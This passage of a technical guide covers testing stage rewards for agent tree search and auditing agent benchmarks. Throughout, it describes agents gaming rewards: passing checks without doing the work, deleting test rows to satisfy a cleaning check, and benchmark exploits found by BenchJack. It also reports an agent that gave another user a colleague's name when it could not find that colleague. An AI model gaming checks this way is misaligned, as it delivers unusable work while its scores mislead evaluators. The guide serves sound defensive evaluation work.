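As in a search, whether to use stage rewards depends on how often the agent already succeeds. If attempts are independent and the agent solves a task 10% of the time, 97% of groups of 32 attempts include at least one success, so the agent can usually learn something from outcome rewards alone. At a 1% success rate, only 28% of groups do. Wang and colleagues follow a similar principle, using stage rewards only when no attempt in a group succeeds or when at least 75% do. Otherwise they use the outcome alone, which limits how often the model can learn from a faulty stage check.

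## Testing a stage reward before relying on it

A designer can find many faults in a stage reward before running a search by writing a few trajectories by hand and scoring them with the reward program. This needs no model calls, and the designer already knows which trajectories are better. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls a reward misspecified when it doesn't preserve the true objective's order of preference. The first test is therefore whether the program ranks the trajectories correctly.

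### Six trajectories and the ranking they need

The table uses invented amounts to apply rules like those of MCTS-Shaped to the Kaggle task. Each stage earns 1 point, except modelling, which earns the model's accuracy, and each tool call subtracts 0.1. The program has the gaps described earlier, so it doesn't count the test rows.

| Trajectory | Calls | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Finishes with honest work | 23 | 7.5 |
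| Finishes by an unusual route, without ever combining the two tables | 23 | −0.3 |
| Does honest work but stops after fitting a model | 22 | 6.6 |
| Passes every check with no useful work | 10 | 8.5 |
| Combines the tables, earns the reward, deletes half the test rows and carries on | 24 | 7.4 |
| Does nothing | 0 | 0 |

A sound reward has to meet four conditions:

1. The two finished solutions come first, and differ only if one makes better predictions.
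2. The honest unfinished trajectory comes next, because the search can still complete it.
3. The trajectories with empty work and lost rows score lower than that.
4. Doing nothing earns exactly 0, and no trajectory with useful work scores less.

This reward gets most of the order wrong. The empty trajectory ranks first, above a finished submission that took an unusual route.

To locate a fault, the designer can switch off one rule at a time and score the same trajectories again. Without the penalty for calls, the honest solution scores 9.8 and the empty one 9.5. The honest solution now ranks higher, but by only 0.3, so the checks need repair as well as the penalty. Without the order gate, the unusual route rises to about 4.5 if the split check accepts tables the agent never combined. It still misses the three stages that depend on the combined table, so the list of stages is also at fault.

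*Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) allows for unusual routes by letting checkpoints pass in any order. On some tasks, a correct final file also earns the credit for earlier checkpoints that the grading program missed. In a search, this credit would come too late to guide the agent, but the finished solution would get the right score. The final check must be strong, because a fake file that passed it would receive full credit.

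The program should also score each trajectory after every call, because a search that backs up immediate rewards compares single steps.

Real failures are a good source of further test cases. *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that had to question a particular colleague in a simulated company's chat system. It couldn't find the right person, so it gave another user that colleague's name. The researchers also required proof that a correct solution to each task earns the full score.

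### Agents that do nothing and agents that cheat

Testing a trajectory that does nothing can expose serious flaws in a reward. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports such a flaw in the airline part of τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service. There, 38% of the tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and an agent passes them if it leaves the database unchanged. An agent that returned empty replies therefore passed 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% for an agent based on GPT-4o.

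A stage reward has the same weakness if its condition is already true at the start. If the data has no missing values, the agent earns the cleaning reward for whatever it does after combining the tables. A designer can prevent this by running every check on the initial state and dropping the stages that already pass.

Zhu and colleagues turned their findings into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which asks developers, among other things, to report the results of trivial agents, provide a program that solves the tasks automatically and investigate odd results in pilot runs. τ-bench, SWE-bench Verified and several other benchmarks they assessed did not report trivial-agent results. They also found a weak event check in CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark. The check counted one type of attack as successful if a certain command appeared in a log, whether or not the command had run, which inflated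 measured performance by 32.5 percentage points.

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchJack, a system that automates the search for such flaws. It uses a coding agent to look for ways to score highly without doing the tasks. BenchJack reached near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular benchmarks without solving a single task.

After one round of patches to the benchmarks BenchJack had exploited, almost all the original exploits stopped working. But when BenchJack attacked the patched benchmarks again, only four of the patches had cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half. On those four benchmarks, further rounds brought the share below 10%. Rerunning the old exploit is therefore a poor test of a repaired stage check, and the designer should look for new exploits.

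The attacker doesn't need to see the checking program. In 2026, *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* told three frontier models to find shortcuts in 1,860 terminal tasks without showing them the checks. The models found a way to pass 22% of the tasks without solving them. A designer could give a model the stage descriptions and the same kind of instruction, then add any successful shortcuts to the hand-written set.

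### How agent benchmarks give partial credit

Many agent benchmarks give partial credit because a plain success rate reveals little about unfinished work. TheAgentCompany has 175 tasks, each with checkpoints worth a number of points. The score for a task is:

S = 0.5 · (points earned / total points) + 0.5 · F

F is 1 if the agent passes every checkpoint and 0 otherwise. With ten checkpoints worth 1 point each, the first nine add 0.05 each and the last adds 0.55.

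The best model that Xu and colleagues tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of the tasks and had an average score of 39.3%. These figures imply, by a calculation that isn't in the paper, that it earned about 48% of the available points on an average task and about 26% on an average unfinished one. The extra weight on completion therefore brings the score closer to the success rate.

The same weighting might not be enough for a search. It would make the final reward equal to the total of the stage rewards, which is 9 in the earlier comparison of plans A and B. Plan B would then score higher than plan A if it finished half the time, but not if it finished a quarter of the time.

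The benchmark in *The Agent's First Day* (2026) uses the share of checkpoints passed as the score, with no bonus for finishing. A task in *UniClawBench* (2026) gives correct completion only 30% of the weight, but caps the score so that well-documented work on the wrong target gets only partial credit. A designer could likewise cap the score of every unfinished trajectory below that of the lowest-scoring finished one. This would correct the choice of the final trajectory but not the averages that guide the search.

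The way a benchmark adds up the steps also matters. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, reports four scores for the same run. Suppose a task has one checkpoint with a single step, which the agent gets right, and another with nine steps, of which it gets three right. The four scores are:

- **Complete success:** 0%
- **Checkpoints fully passed:** 50%
- **Average fraction of each checkpoint:** 67%
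- **Fraction of all steps:** 40%

The second or third score would strongly reward a search for finding small checkpoints. The ten stages of MCTS-Shaped have a similar imbalance.

*ClawMark* (2026) always reports strict task success alongside its weighted score because the two measure different things. The same practice works for testing a search, but the weights transfer less well. A benchmark normally scores an agent after it has stopped, while a search uses the score to decide what the agent tries next. A scoring error in a few runs barely changes a benchmark average, but a search may select exactly those runs.

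### Running the search with a hidden evaluation

The next test is to run the search on a few tasks and record, for each run, the stage credit and the result of a final evaluation hidden from both the agent and the search. For a Kaggle task, this evaluation should open the submission file, match each prediction to a test row and score it against the hidden answer.

*Automating ML for Science* (2026) uses this kind of separation. A second agent scores the results on held-out data with a standard program instead of the searching agent's own code. Another agent inspects every trajectory for gaming, and the researchers compared its judgments with human judgments. They designed these protections after a pilot study exposed shortcuts.

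About every ten rounds, the search should save the trajectory it would return if it stopped then, so that the designer can evaluate all the saved trajectories after the search ends. This shows whether a larger budget improves the result or only increases the stage credit. The hidden data also has to resemble the data the user cares about, or the scores may be misleading, as they were on the song-tempo task.

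The designer can also spoil the evaluation by adjusting the reward 20 times and keeping the version with the best hidden score, because this starts to fit the reward to the hidden data. Setting aside a few tasks until the final version is ready avoids this.

### Warning signs in the search log

The clearest sign of trouble is stage credit that rises while completion stays flat. This pattern is normal early on, because the agent has to pass the first stages before it can finish, but it is suspicious once branches are much longer than a legitimate solution.

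Counting trajectories by the last stage they passed shows whether many stop at the same stage. If they do, the next stage may be hard, or its check may be rejecting good work. Running the check on a hand-written solution to the same task shows which explanation is right. Such a count would show whether a single check caused MCTS-Shaped's failures on Forest Cover.

If many branches earn the same early reward, the backup rule may be the cause. For example, a tree might contain 50 stage rewards, 40 of them for combining the tables, while only two branches have begun feature engineering. Backing up path totals, or their maximum, should reduce this repetition.

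Comparing the number of calls in each stage with that of an honest run can also reveal shortcuts. Reading a file takes only one call, but an agent that always cleans the data in one call may be deleting every row or column with a missing value. Some tables do need little cleaning, so the designer still has to look at the result before concluding that the agent took a shortcut.

Unusually consistent success is also worth investigating. Zhu and colleagues noticed that agents always succeeded at one type of attack in CVE-Bench, and traced this to a shortcut in the network setup. Removing the shortcut lowered the success rate by 10%.

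### Ten runs with more credit and fewer usable results

In this invented example, a designer runs a search ten times with an outcome reward and ten times with stage rewards added. The designer calculates the stage credit for the first set afterward, so it doesn't guide the search. "Usable" means the submission passes the hidden evaluation. The last column counts the calls for cleaning and feature engineering in the second set.

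| Run | Credit, outcome reward | Usable | Credit, stage rewards | Usable | Preparation calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Yes | 10 | Yes | 8 |
| 2 | 10 | Yes | 10 | No | 2 |
| 3 | 10 | Yes | 10 | No | 2 |
| 4 | 10 | Yes | 10 | Yes | 9 |
| 5 | 10 | Yes | 10 | No | 2 |
| 6 | 4 | No | 10 | No | 2 |
| 7 | 3 | No | 10 | No | 3 |
| 8 | 3 | No | 6 | No | 7 |
| 9 | 2 | No | 10 | Yes | 7 |
| 10 | 2 | No | 5 | No | 6 |
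| **Mean or total** | **6.4** | **5** | **9.1** | **3** | **4.8** |

Mean credit rises from 6.4 to 9.1, but the number of usable submissions falls from five to three. The fall alone is weak evidence because the standard error of the difference is about two runs in ten. The five runs that earned full credit but failed the hidden evaluation are much stronger evidence, since full credit should mean that the agent finished the task.

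Those five runs also used only two or three preparation calls, while the usable runs used seven to nine. Suppose the designer opens the five files and finds too few rows in each, because the agent deleted every row with a missing input. This passed the cleaning check in one call but removed part of the test data.

The hand-written trajectory with lost rows reproduces the fault, because it scores almost as much as the honest solution. The fix is to count the test rows after every change to the combined table and again in the submission. Raising the final reward would not help, because faulty runs would also pass the weak submission check and receive it.

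A different pattern would require a different change. If the files had every row but poor predictions, the relevant test would be the trajectory with no useful work, and the designer would need a better check on feature engineering. If most runs had stopped at nine points, the relevant test would be the trajectory that stops early, and the designer would probably need to change the final reward or the credit that unfinished runs keep.

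After the repair, the designer should repeat the runs and again count those that earn full credit but produce an unusable result. If there are none among thirty full-credit runs, the designer can conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 10%, but three runs would be too few to conclude much.

### Switching off one rule at a time

These tests can show that a reward is safe enough to use, but not which of its rules are helping. Chittepu and colleagues didn't test the rules of MCTS-Shaped separately, but four comparisons would do this:

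- **Once-only payment on or off.** If completion stays the same and no path earns a stage twice with the rule off, the agents weren't farming rewards, and the rule is only a safeguard.
- **Order gate on or off.** More usable submissions without the gate would suggest that it was blocking valid routes. More full-credit failures would suggest that it was hiding a weak check on a late stage.
- **Path totals or immediate rewards in the backup.** Path totals can reach about 10 while a single reward is at most about 1, so the designer has to adjust the exploration weight too. Otherwise the comparison also changes how much the search explores.
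- **Feedback text with and without stage rewards.** This needs four versions: both, only the text, only the rewards, and neither. An outcome reward stays in place throughout. If the text alone brings most of the gain, the designer can keep the hints and avoid the risks of stage rewards.

The first three rules have no effect without stage rewards, so testing every combination takes 18 versions: 16 with stage rewards and two without. At the published cost of MCTS-Shaped with GPT-4.1-mini, ten runs per task of all 18 versions would come to about $335 on five tasks or $1,000 on all 15. (This estimate isn't in the paper, and some versions may need more calls than others.)

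With 150 runs per version and a completion rate near 0.6, a difference has to be about 11 percentage points to exceed two standard errors. Detecting a five-point difference by the same standard would take almost 800 runs per version. It makes sense to run the feedback comparison first, because its result determines whether the other three matter.
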